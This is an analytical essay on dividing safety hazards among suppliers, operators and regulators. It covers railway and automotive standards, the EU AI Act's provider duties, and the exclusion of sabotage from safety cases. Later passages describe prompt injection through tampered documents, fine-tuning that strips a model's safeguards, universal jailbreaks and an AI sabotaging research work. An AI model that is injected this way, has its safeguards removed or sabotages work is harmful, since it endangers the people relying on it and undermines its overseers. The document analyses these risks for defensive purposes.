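People in different jobs have different reasons to want more conditions or fewer. A safety manager may add one to be cautious, while a salesperson may want fewer for fear that customers will object. A project team that is short of money may prefer a condition to a design change because the customer will bear the cost. Future users who help draft the list can point out conditions that are unclear or impractical.

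An ambiguous condition can be worse than a missing one, because people think they have complied with it. "Restart the controller after a fault" could mean restarting the software or switching off the power. If only switching off the power clears the fault, a technician who restarts the software will put a dangerous controller back into service and record the job as done.

A better version would be: "After a fault, the maintenance technician must switch the controller off and on again at the power supply. A software restart does not clear the fault, and the controller could then move the points under a train." This version specifies who must act, what they must do and which hazard it prevents. The technician can follow it without reading the controller's safety case. The explanation is worth including because people are more likely to break a rule if they can't see its purpose, especially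 after breaking it a few times without harm.

Some conditions are clear but make the product useless. For example, a controller that must not operate below −5 °C would be of little use in a Swedish winter. Before writing a condition, the manufacturer should check that the safety argument needs it and that no reasonable design change would remove the need. This is easiest early in the project, when the design can still change and the customer has not yet fixed its own requirements.

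### Components built for an unknown customer

Car parts suppliers often develop a component before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and facts about the car, documents these assumptions, and develops the component to suit them. The carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold for the actual car.

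For example, the supplier of a steering motor controller might assume that a car can tolerate an incorrect steering force for 50 milliseconds, and design the controller to cut the power within 40 milliseconds. The carmaker then finds that its new car would leave the lane unless the force stopped within 20 milliseconds. It can fit a weaker motor, ask for a faster controller, or look for evidence that the difference is acceptable. The supplier's argument contains no error, so the carmaker would not find this hazard by reviewing the component alone.

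This check works only for assumptions that somebody has written down and passed on. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in June 1996. Its navigation units came from Ariane 4, and their software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's engineers left this conversion unprotected because they reasoned the value would stay well within the limit.

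Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the value went over the limit. The main and backup units ran the same software, so both shut down. The calculation that failed wasn't needed after lift-off on Ariane 5. The inquiry board found that the parties had agreed not to include Ariane 5's flight path in the requirements for the navigation units. As a result, nobody had checked the old assumption against the new rocket.

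### Driverless trains in Europe

A safety analysis can depend heavily on other people's systems. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), from a European research project, examines the software that would drive trains without a driver. It first sets a tolerable failure rate for each function, based on the severity of the accident its failure could cause. It then identifies "external safety barriers", which are protections outside the software, and relaxes the tolerable rate to account for them.

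Suppose the tolerable rate for a fatal accident is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an external barrier prevents 99 out of 100 such accidents, the software may fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If nobody provides the barrier, the accident rate is 100 times the tolerable rate. Foreste and colleagues therefore treat the barriers as safety-related application conditions for systems outside the project. The list of these conditions takes up about 16 of the report's 87 pages.

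One assumption concerns the train's horn, which has to be tested daily, either by sensors or by the operator's staff. Alternatively, the train's computer could report horn faults with a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, or microphones could confirm that the horn has sounded. These options make different parties responsible for checking the horn. If the operator expects the train's manufacturer to monitor it, and the manufacturer expects the operator to test it, nobody will know when it stops working.

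The division of work within the project leaves similar gaps. Other teams are responsible for the cameras and sensors, for remote driving and for hazards from how railways will use the trains. But detecting an obstacle and reacting to it are hard to analyse separately, so somebody has to combine the results. Foreste and colleagues did not know whether anyone had planned this.

They also describe an earlier project whose safety experts gave the designers a list of hazards but had little further contact with them. The designers dealt with only some of the safety topics, and gaps that the experts had found in version 0.3.0 of the specification were still there in version 1.0.0. This is a research design, so there is time to close the gaps before it carries passengers. But the project shows that delivering a list of hazards does not ensure that the recipient will act on it.

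### Making sure a transfer works

A transferred condition needs a named recipient, such as the railway's maintenance department, rather than "the user". Otherwise, each side can leave the work to the other. Weits and Stanghellini describe projects in which the customer supplies data and assumes that the supplier will check it, but the supplier does not like to question the customer's data, so nobody checks it properly for a long time.

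The party that receives a condition of use must also be able to carry it out. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in October 2017, the signalling system stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to trains. RAIB's official accident investigation, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), reports that one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30 km/h. The restrictions had failed to load after a computer restart, but a display showed them as loaded, according to Network Rail's summary of the same name. A rule telling staff to check that display would not have helped, even if they had followed it.

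The UK rail regulator's page *Command, controlling and signalling* says Hitachi STS should provide a technical solution so that nobody has to verify uploaded speed restrictions by hand. This would return the task to Hitachi STS, the company that can change the software.

The recipient must then accept the condition, and someone must record the acceptance. Crossrail, the project that built London's Elizabeth line, had a panel for hazards that its designers could not fully control. According to Zerkani (2023), in *System Safety for Complex Projects*, the panel managed the transfer of the remaining risks to the future operators and maintainers, and the project recorded the resulting actions in a hazard database shared by all its contractors. The contractors spent months, and in some cases years, identifying and managing hazards, and agreeing safety requirements and transferring actions took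 months more.

Somebody has to check that the recipient has done what it agreed to do. When one Crossrail contractor passed a hazard to another, the database linked the two records, and the contractor that accepted the hazard had to supply evidence that it had dealt with it. Customers also need to check what they receive. After the Cambrian incident, ORR (2023), the rail regulator, described a procedure for how a client should rely on a reused system that was approved earlier, and how far the client should review independent assessments itself.

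The owner of the station's hazard log should keep the entry for the points controller open until the yearly test is in the rulebook and the first test record has come back. The testing can also lapse later, for example when the railway changes its maintenance contractor, so the owner should ask for the latest test record every year and reopen the entry if there isn't one.

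## Dividing hazards among AI model providers, deployers and modifiers

A company that buys access to an AI model often retrains it, connects it to other software, and uses it for work its developer never tested, whereas a railway rarely rewires the points controller it buys. Each company between the developer and the person harmed may change the hazard and may assign responsibility for it to another company.

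The chain usually starts with a model provider, which trains a general-purpose model. An application builder turns the model into a product. A deployer uses the product under its own authority, and users work with it or receive its output. A downstream modifier changes the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. One company can hold several of these roles.

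### Five hazards on one chain

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes another company's AI model to make an office assistant for clinics. The assistant drafts visit notes, answers patients' messages and renews prescriptions. A clinic buys it and also uses it to shortlist applicants for nursing jobs.

| Hazard | Who is likely to know of it | Who can reduce it | Who is responsible on paper in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
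| False output: a note omits an allergy | Model company (general error rates), doctors (particular errors) | Model company by training, software firm by checking notes against records, clinic by giving doctors time to read them | Software firm, if the assistant is high-risk medical software; clinic for following the instructions |
| Removed safeguards: the assistant gives dangerous advice that the original model refused to give | Software firm, if it repeats the safety tests | Software firm; model company, if it runs the fine-tuning service | Model company for the original model; often nobody for the modified model |
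| Unsafe tool access: the assistant renews the wrong prescription | Software firm and the clinic's IT staff | Both, by limiting what the assistant can do | Software firm, if the assistant is high-risk |
| Biased decisions: it ranks equally qualified nurses differently | Clinic, if it compares results between groups | All three companies | Probably the clinic, which chose to use it for hiring |
| Leaked data: one patient's details appear in a message to another | The patient who receives them, then the clinic | Software firm and clinic by access controls, model company by not training on patient records | Usually the clinic, under data protection law |

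The party responsible for a hazard may have little power over it. For example, the clinic can discover that its shortlists are biased, but it can't retrain the model. The model company can retrain it, but may not know that anyone uses it to hire nurses. All three companies could write "transferred" beside this hazard in their logs. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer from their definition of mitigation and count only measures that themselves reduce harm.

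Real chains are often longer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes builders who reach a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. Others build on an intermediate product, such as Microsoft's Copilot, whose maker may lack full information about the OpenAI model inside it. In such a chain, the software firm could ask its supplier a sensible question about the model that the supplier can't answer.

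### Why engineers place harm elsewhere

Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they often thought preventing it was outside their agency, capability or responsibility, and almost always thought it was a job for someone outside their team.

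Their reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. One participant near the top compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer might turn into gun barrels. In the middle, an engineer who had built a translation demonstration from open-source parts did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Closer to users, a technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers.

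Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. This lets engineers specialise and reuse each other's code, but it also gets them used to ignoring what happens outside their own part, including effects on people. The participants could discuss harm once they stepped outside their role as engineers, so a lecture on ethics would probably change little. Regular contact with the people who use their work would help more.

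The interviews predate ChatGPT, and the researchers recruited some participants through existing contacts, so we can't tell how common these views are today. But the incentive to think this way remains, because a general-purpose model has many more possible uses than a translation demo.

Modular thinking also suits AI less well than it suits railway equipment. An engineer can take a suspect circuit out of a controller, test it and fit another. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. If the clinic's assistant omits allergies, the cause could be the original training data, the software firm's examples, or the way the two combined, and inspecting the finished model may not reveal which.

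The builder may also not know how its work overlaps with work done further up the supply chain. Suppose the software firm tests its assistant on a public collection of medical conversations that the model company had already used for training. The assistant will do better on the test than with new patients, and neither company could find the problem by checking only its own work.

Hopkins and colleagues also found that when a company has to explain an AI decision using explanations from its suppliers, its explanation becomes less accurate as the chain gets longer or wider. A nurse who asks why the clinic rejected an application may therefore get a poor answer even if every company cooperates. In another experiment, making the upstream model fairer by certain definitions changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in the models built on it.

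### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. The text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a deployer or other company can become the provider of a system that is already on the market:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
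- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications as a high-risk use. If the office assistant was not already high-risk, the clinic probably becomes its provider by using it to shortlist nurses. If it was already high-risk, the new use could count as a substantial modification, which would also make the clinic the provider. The clinic would then have to manage the risks of a model it did not build. These duties, like the other rules for high-risk systems, don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

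The rule is harder to apply when the change is gradual. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) uses the example of a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Its recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare applicants. If this use makes the company a provider, many ordinary employers will become providers too. If it doesn't, a biased summary could influence hiring without anyone having to analyse the risk.

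An AI agent, which can plan and use other software, might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Article 25 fits this case poorly because it depends on a company changing the system's purpose.

A vendor can also affect who becomes the provider by choosing the scope of its assessment. Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated it. Suppose a vendor assesses its recruitment tool only for entry-level shop jobs, and a retailer then uses it to hire managers. The retailer may have made a substantial modification and taken on the vendor's duties, whereas a broader assessment would have left those duties with the vendor. Schnurr describes the breadth of the assessment as a strategic choice for the vendor.

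Some hazards arise without anyone making a substantial modification. Another of Schnurr's examples is a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses the estimate to set how readily a ward alarm sounds. The first vendor releases an update that is more accurate for elderly patients, and its original assessment already allowed for such updates. If the update moved, say, 80 of every 1,000 patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, the alarm would apply looser limits to those 80, although its vendor chose the limits for patients whom the old version had rated low-risk. Even though nobody has modified the alarm, it could miss some patients it would have caught before.

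### One third of the training compute

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission treats a modification that used more than one third as much compute (the number of calculations) as the original training as an indication of such a change.

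For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a small piece of text). If the model has 100 billion parameters, its original training covered about 17 trillion tokens, and a modifier would reach the threshold after training it on another 5.6 trillion.

The software firm needs far less. If it trains three times on 20,000 clinic conversations of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 60 million tokens.

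Removing safeguards can take even less. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely, so the software firm could weaken them by accident. The last row of the table assumes ten examples of 500 tokens, repeated five times.

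| Modification of the 10²⁵ model | Tokens | Operations | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just enough to reach the threshold | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on clinic conversations | 60 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | about 1 in 220 million |

The European Commission (2025) accepts that few modifications may currently reach the compute threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A high threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork. Compute is a reasonable proxy for how much a model has learned but a poor one for lost safeguards, because a model that already has a dangerous capability needs very little training to stop refusing dangerous requests.

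Under the guidelines, a small modification could still count as significant, since the compute threshold is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original model's training compute. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand conversations can reasonably expect not to become a provider.

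The original provider should then keep the hazard in its own analysis. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. But a provider can foresee many smaller modifications, and it has been public knowledge since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, so they have little excuse for leaving this hazard out. Providers of less capable models have no equivalent duty, and there may be no one responsible for the hazard.

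The threshold also depends on what the modifier knows. If it can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and is not classed as having systemic risk, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ if the modifier knows that figure and about 90 times lower if it can't work it out. A model company that keeps its compute secret can therefore make customers who modify its model more likely to count as providers.

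A modifier that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The developer still controls the model's parameters, and the Commission says this control may be an important factor.

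### What the model provider must pass on

A model provider must give information to builders whether or not they modify the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider's documents must give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of these documents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, licence, number of parameters, input and output formats, and information about the training data.

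That list doesn't include error rates, safety test results or known failures. The model company could complete every item without telling the software firm that the model tends to drop allergies from long notes. This would probably fall short of Article 53's general requirement, but the firm would have to suspect the problem before it could object. Since July 2026, builders have been able to report such breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They have to identify themselves. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but a small firm may still hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't replace.

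Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply these documents unless the model has systemic risk. Anyone can examine the parameters of these open models, but that is a poor substitute for a list of known failures, especially for a firm with five employees.

When a customer takes over as the provider of a high-risk system, Article 25 requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes, give the new provider targeted access for testing, and supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

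The software firm could add such a sentence to its terms. If the clinic used the assistant for hiring anyway, it would have a provider's duties but no right to see the firm's failure records. The exemption is understandable, because a firm that sells a scheduling tool shouldn't have to share its records with every customer who misuses it. But the sentence reduces the risk only if it stops customers from using the tool for hiring.

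The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are stricter on the related question of whether a system is high-risk in the first place. They treat an exclusion in the terms of service as insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The draft is not binding, but regulators should read the exemption in Article 25 the same way. Otherwise, a vendor could advertise its assistant to recruiters and still refuse to help them comply.

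The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and services. Schnurr questions how this can work for an AI agent that calls an online search engine while running. The search company may not know that it has become a supplier to a high-risk system. The Act exempts free and open-source tools, but free search engines are usually not open source. If a false search result leads the agent to renew the wrong prescription, there may be no agreement covering the error.

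### Usage policies and licences

Model companies also divide hazards through their usage terms. For certain uses that affect consumers, including healthcare and employment, Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires that a qualified professional review the output before it becomes final and that the business disclose its use of AI. This assigns the hazard of false output to a reviewer who may be able to catch it, but the policy doesn't set a minimum share of errors to catch. In the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes.

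Meta's licence for Llama 4, a model released for download in April 2025, transfers much more to users. They are solely responsible for deciding whether the model suits their purpose, and they assume the risks of using it. The accompanying policy requires them to tell people about any known dangers of their AI system. A small firm that makes clinic software can disclose only the dangers it knows about, and Meta is likely to know more about the model's dangers than the firm does.

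The Llama 4 licence lets companies use the model without paying, but those with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence. The accompanying policy withholds the licence's rights from companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts use by number of users doesn't count as free and open source, so Meta can't rely on the open-source exemption from giving builders documentation.

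A licence can transfer the role of provider. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission considers that company the provider of the model. The company then has to document the model's training, even though it did not observe it.

### What each side needs from the other

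Model providers reply that only the deployer knows the context, and they are largely right. Omitting a patient's allergy may do no harm in a draft that a doctor checks against the patient's record, but it could be fatal in a message sent straight to a pharmacy. The provider can't tell from testing the model which will happen.

Deployers reply that only the provider can inspect the model, and this is also largely true. The clinic cannot see the training data or most of the provider's tests. It also handles too few cases to discover rare failures. Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous error in one note out of 50,000, and each of 200 clinics produces 10,000 notes a year. One clinic would expect an error every five years and might dismiss it as a fluke. A provider that received reports from all 200 would expect 40 a year and could look for a pattern.

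The clinics have to report the assistant's errors to the software firm, including those that doctors corrected in time. They also need to tell the firm what they use the assistant for, which other systems it can control and how often staff overrule it. The firm should tell the model's provider about anything that concerns the underlying model.

In return, the model company should disclose the failures it knows about, with their rates and the test conditions. It should also warn customers before an update and keep the old version available long enough for them to compare the two. Disclosing error rates should pose little risk to trade secrets, which Article 25 protects, because the rates reveal little about how a company trained its model. Schnurr warns, however, that suppliers may stop serving high-risk uses if their duties are too uncertain. The EU's AI Office can publish voluntary contract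 terms, so that small firms don't have to negotiate each item with a much larger supplier.

A modifier needs the provider's safety tests as well as their results. Suppose the original model gave 2 harmful answers to 1,000 test questions, and the software firm gets 60 when it repeats the test after fine-tuning. The model company's figure was correct, but it is not evidence about the product the clinic is buying. The software firm has to repair the safeguards or add its own, then run the test again.

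The software firm is also the best owner of hazards that arise from combining the parts, because it is the only company that deals with both of the other companies. It can remove some of these hazards without learning anything more about the model. For example, it could let the assistant prepare a prescription renewal but require a pharmacist to send it, or prevent the assistant from opening one patient's record while it writes to another's. If the firm can't get the information it needs about a function and can't test it adequately, it should ship the assistant with that function switched off.

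## Leaving deliberate attack out of safety analysis

The companies that supply the clinic's assistant may make mistakes, but they all want it to work. Someone who deliberately tries to make it renew the wrong prescription is a different kind of hazard, which safety engineers have traditionally left to a separate security analysis. Safety analysis does cover careless or curious users, because their actions count as foreseeable misuse.

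### Why an attacker breaks the arithmetic

Failure rates describe random failures. If two independent barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million demands. When someone who can disable both attacks, the probability of failure is close to 1. A third independent barrier with the same failure rate reduces the probability of random failure to one in a billion, but it adds no protection against an attacker if the same password switches off all three.

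Suppose the level control on the solvent tank fails once in ten years, and two such barriers stand between that failure and an overflow. Random failures then cause about 10⁻⁷ overflows a year. A capable attacker who tries once in 10,000 years adds 10⁻⁴ a year, which is 1,000 times as much. Like other exclusions, leaving the attacker out of a safety case drops a term from the risk estimate, in this case by assuming that nobody attacks.

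An attacker can also choose when to attack. If maintenance staff take one barrier out of service for nine hours a year, a random fault has about a one in 1,000 chance of occurring during those hours, but an attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can wait until then to attack.

Engineers have a good reason not to put an attack rate into the same calculation. A valve's past failures are a fair guide to its future ones, but attackers learn, and a war or a newly published hacking tool can suddenly change how many attackers there are. Any rate would be largely a guess, although leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to zero.

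Some protection doesn't depend on knowing how often attacks happen. A mechanical float valve with no network connection would protect better against a remote attacker than a third electronic barrier, because the attacker would have to come to the plant to disable the valve.

### Enemies, saboteurs and aircraft

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing design features specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats this exemption for reactors licensed under the newest set of rules.

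Operators still have to defend their plants against a "design basis threat", a set of attackers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines. Under the 1967 rule, operators are therefore responsible for defending against some attackers and the state for defending against others.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first large study of reactor accident probabilities, left sabotage out of its figures. It put the chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in 5 billion per year. Its analysts used fault trees, a method that NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Fault trees calculate the probability of an accident from failure rates, and there is no such rate for a saboteur's actions.

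Readers of the draft noticed that it left out sabotage. About 90 organisations and individuals sent comments, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) has a section on sabotage. But the study's executive summary, which more people were likely to read, has a heading on whether the study covered all accidents and none on sabotage. Even a small omitted risk can far exceed a very low estimate. For example, if sabotage had added a hypothetical risk of one in 100 million per year, the total would have been about 50 times the published figure.

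Aircraft crashes are the clearest example of the difference between chance and intent. At the plant with 20,000 flights a year overhead, the estimated crash frequency was 8 × 10⁻⁸ per year, low enough to leave crashes out of the analysis. That estimate assumes that aircraft come down at random and so are unlikely to hit a small building, which does not hold when a hijacker is aiming at it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) gives two reasons for leaving aircraft attacks out of the design basis threat. A private security force with legally available weapons cannot reasonably be expected to stop an airliner, and such an attack resembles one by an enemy of the United States. The Commission considers preventing it the federal government's responsibility, and works with the air defence command, the aviation regulator and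 the intelligence agencies.

The NRC's 2009 rule requires designers of most new reactors to assess the effects of a large commercial aircraft hitting the plant. They must show that, with less reliance on operators, the core stays cooled or the containment stays intact, and the spent fuel stays cooled or its pool stays intact. Since 2002, operating plants have also needed plans for coping with large fires and explosions "from any cause".

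When the operator can't stop an attacker from crashing an aircraft into the plant, it is sensible for the designer to analyse how the plant would behave after the crash. The designer can do this without knowing who might attack or how often.

Under *The Sunset Rule* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026), the design requirement lapses on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. The NRC has already left it out of its newest licensing rules. The NRC never considered the requirement necessary for adequate protection. It also argues that hardened cockpit doors and better airport security have made an attack much less likely, and that other rules cover the fires and explosions.

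Critics replied that those other rules cover the response to damage, not the initial design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that the objectives differ slightly but did not change its decision. I think the critics have the better argument, because a response plan works only if people and equipment survive the impact, and a thick wall doesn't depend on them.

The cost argument is also awkward because the requirement would disappear just as designers began to propose reactors that it might actually change. Some of these designs may have no containment like that of a large conventional plant, so protecting them against aircraft would cost more than the 2009 analysis allowed for. The NRC expects their smaller size and passive safety features to make up for part of the lost protection, and it has promised a full cost-benefit analysis before it removes the rule.

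The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* describes a larger revision, proposed in June 2026, that would replace prescriptive security rules with ones that address "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could dramatically weaken their defences. As with the insulin pump's "credible hazards", the effect depends largely on who decides which risks are credible.

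### How engineering standards divide the work

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, requires analysts to consider malevolent or unauthorised action when they identify hazards. If they find such action reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threat analysis, so the detailed work happens outside the safety analysis.

In cars, the split between safety and security follows from how the standards define their scope. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and a brake controller that obeys a forged but valid command is not malfunctioning. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity to other standards. A team could therefore comply with both without considering who might send such a command.

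HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK's Department for Transport, treats cybersecurity as a third discipline beside these two, with its own UN regulation. But it also recommends requiring vehicles that use wireless data to stay safe if the signals are lost or corrupted, whether by accident or malice.

Engineers have to test for both random errors and deliberate attacks, because the two produce different patterns of error. Suppose a car rejects any satellite position that jumps by more than two metres. This check catches most random errors, but an attacker who shifts the position by 10 cm every second passes it each time. After 30 seconds, the car's estimated position is off by three metres, about the width of a lane.

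### What changes when a safety case admits attack

Robin Bloomfield and colleagues have argued that engineers cannot show a system is safe without considering whether it is secure. They call a safety case that considers security "security-informed". The table applies the idea to the railway points controller from earlier, which has a main circuit and a backup.

| Original claim | What the author must add |
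|---|---|
| The two circuits fail independently | No single password, software update or maintenance laptop can disable both |
| Dangerous failures occur about 4 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour | This rate covers chance failures only, and a separate claim states which attackers the controller resists |
| The installed software is the version that the assessor approved | Nobody could have replaced it during delivery or maintenance without detection |
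| The yearly test reveals faults in the backup | An attacker cannot forge the test result |
| The argument holds for the controller's 20-year life | Somebody reviews it whenever a relevant weakness becomes public |

The first row matters most because the low failure rate comes from multiplying two probabilities. If one laptop can reach both circuits, the multiplication is still correct for chance failures, but the railway cannot use it to judge the risk of attack.

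The item in the last row is the most expensive. Steel wears at a fairly predictable rate, but an adequate password system can become useless within a day if someone publishes a way around it.

### The case for keeping safety and security apart

Signalling systems change slowly, but they may need security updates as often as ordinary office computers do. Weits and Stanghellini therefore want to keep safety and security separate as subjects, even though a failure in either can end in the same catastrophe. They quote the engineer Norbert Howe, who compares the two to sides of the same coin.

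If security patches arrive monthly and each reassessment of the safety case takes six months, the railway will always run software with known weaknesses. Weits and Stanghellini have seen security patches listed alongside faults in the interlocking, the logic that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. A patch on that list may have to wait for the next safety release.

This is a serious objection to one large document that covers everything, but a much weaker one to two documents that refer to each other.

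For example, the safety case could rely on a single claim from the security case, that only an authorised signaller can send a command to the points. The security team could then change passwords, encryption and network equipment as often as it liked, as long as the claim stayed true. The safety case would refer to the current security case rather than a particular version, so it would not need revising after a routine patch.

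The reference has to work in both directions. If the security team learns that the claim has failed, it must tell the safety team the same day, because trains may have to slow down or stop. A patch can also create a hazard. For example, stronger encryption might increase the controller's response time from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds when the safety case allows at most 0.5. The security team needs a short list of such limits and an automatic test for each, so that it can install most patches immediately and send only those that fail for assessment.

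### When ordinary text can carry an attack

Safety and security are harder to separate for AI systems that read text. A conventional points controller accepts a few fixed commands, and a sentence in a maintenance manual cannot change what it does. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker who can edit a web page, an email or a manual may therefore be able to influence any model that reads it, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

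The attacker does not need to break into the system, because the system reads documents as part of its normal operation. A safety analyst who assumes that no input is malicious excludes the hazard, and a security analyst who looks only for intruders may miss it too.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. AI weakens four assumptions that operators of these systems have long relied on: bounded behaviour, separated networks, components they can inspect and decisions at human speed.

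Their main example is a hypothetical software assistant for electricity grid staff. It reads engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advice. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, who is tired, short of time and surrounded by alarms, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. The switching strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other software reuses the same false information, which delays recovery.

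This grid nominally has two barriers, the assistant and the operator who checks its advice. If the assistant gives unsafe advice 1% of the time and the operator misses 10% of it, an unsafe action follows once in 1,000 recommendations. But if the operator checks the advice against the manual that the attacker altered, the unsafe advice will look correct. The operator is a second barrier only if they can check the advice against a source that the attacker can't reach, such as a printed procedure or a direct measurement from the line.

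Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what the assistant can do, through narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to undo its actions. These measures work whether the bad advice comes from an attacker or an ordinary error, so a safety case can count them as reducing risk without an estimate of how often attacks happen.

They also warn about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. A safety case may exclude prompt injection on the grounds that no AI system is connected to the control room. That exclusion fails once an engineer pastes a fault report into a public chatbot and follows its advice.

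### Anthropic's insiders

AI companies also have to decide which thieves to defend against. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), sets a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could, for instance, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

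The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, among others. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic excludes them because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about employees. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

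Here, a "sophisticated" insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard covers "basic" insiders, who have neither, but excludes sophisticated insiders, the employees who would find it easiest to steal the weights.

Anthropic explains the change by saying that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request) than through theft. It says the few employees who could steal the model don't significantly affect that risk. For models that can automate AI research, its main concern is that the AI itself will sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't usually require stolen weights.

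This explanation is better than most because it names the excluded group and gives a reason that outsiders can examine. But I don't find it convincing for the weapons threat, because a single thief who posts the weights online gives them to large numbers of people. Anthropic doesn't say how many employees have access or how likely each is to steal the weights. If 200 had access and each had a one in 20,000 chance per year of stealing them, the annual risk would be about 1%. Anthropic also cannot recall a stolen model, whereas it can fix a jailbreak after discovering it.

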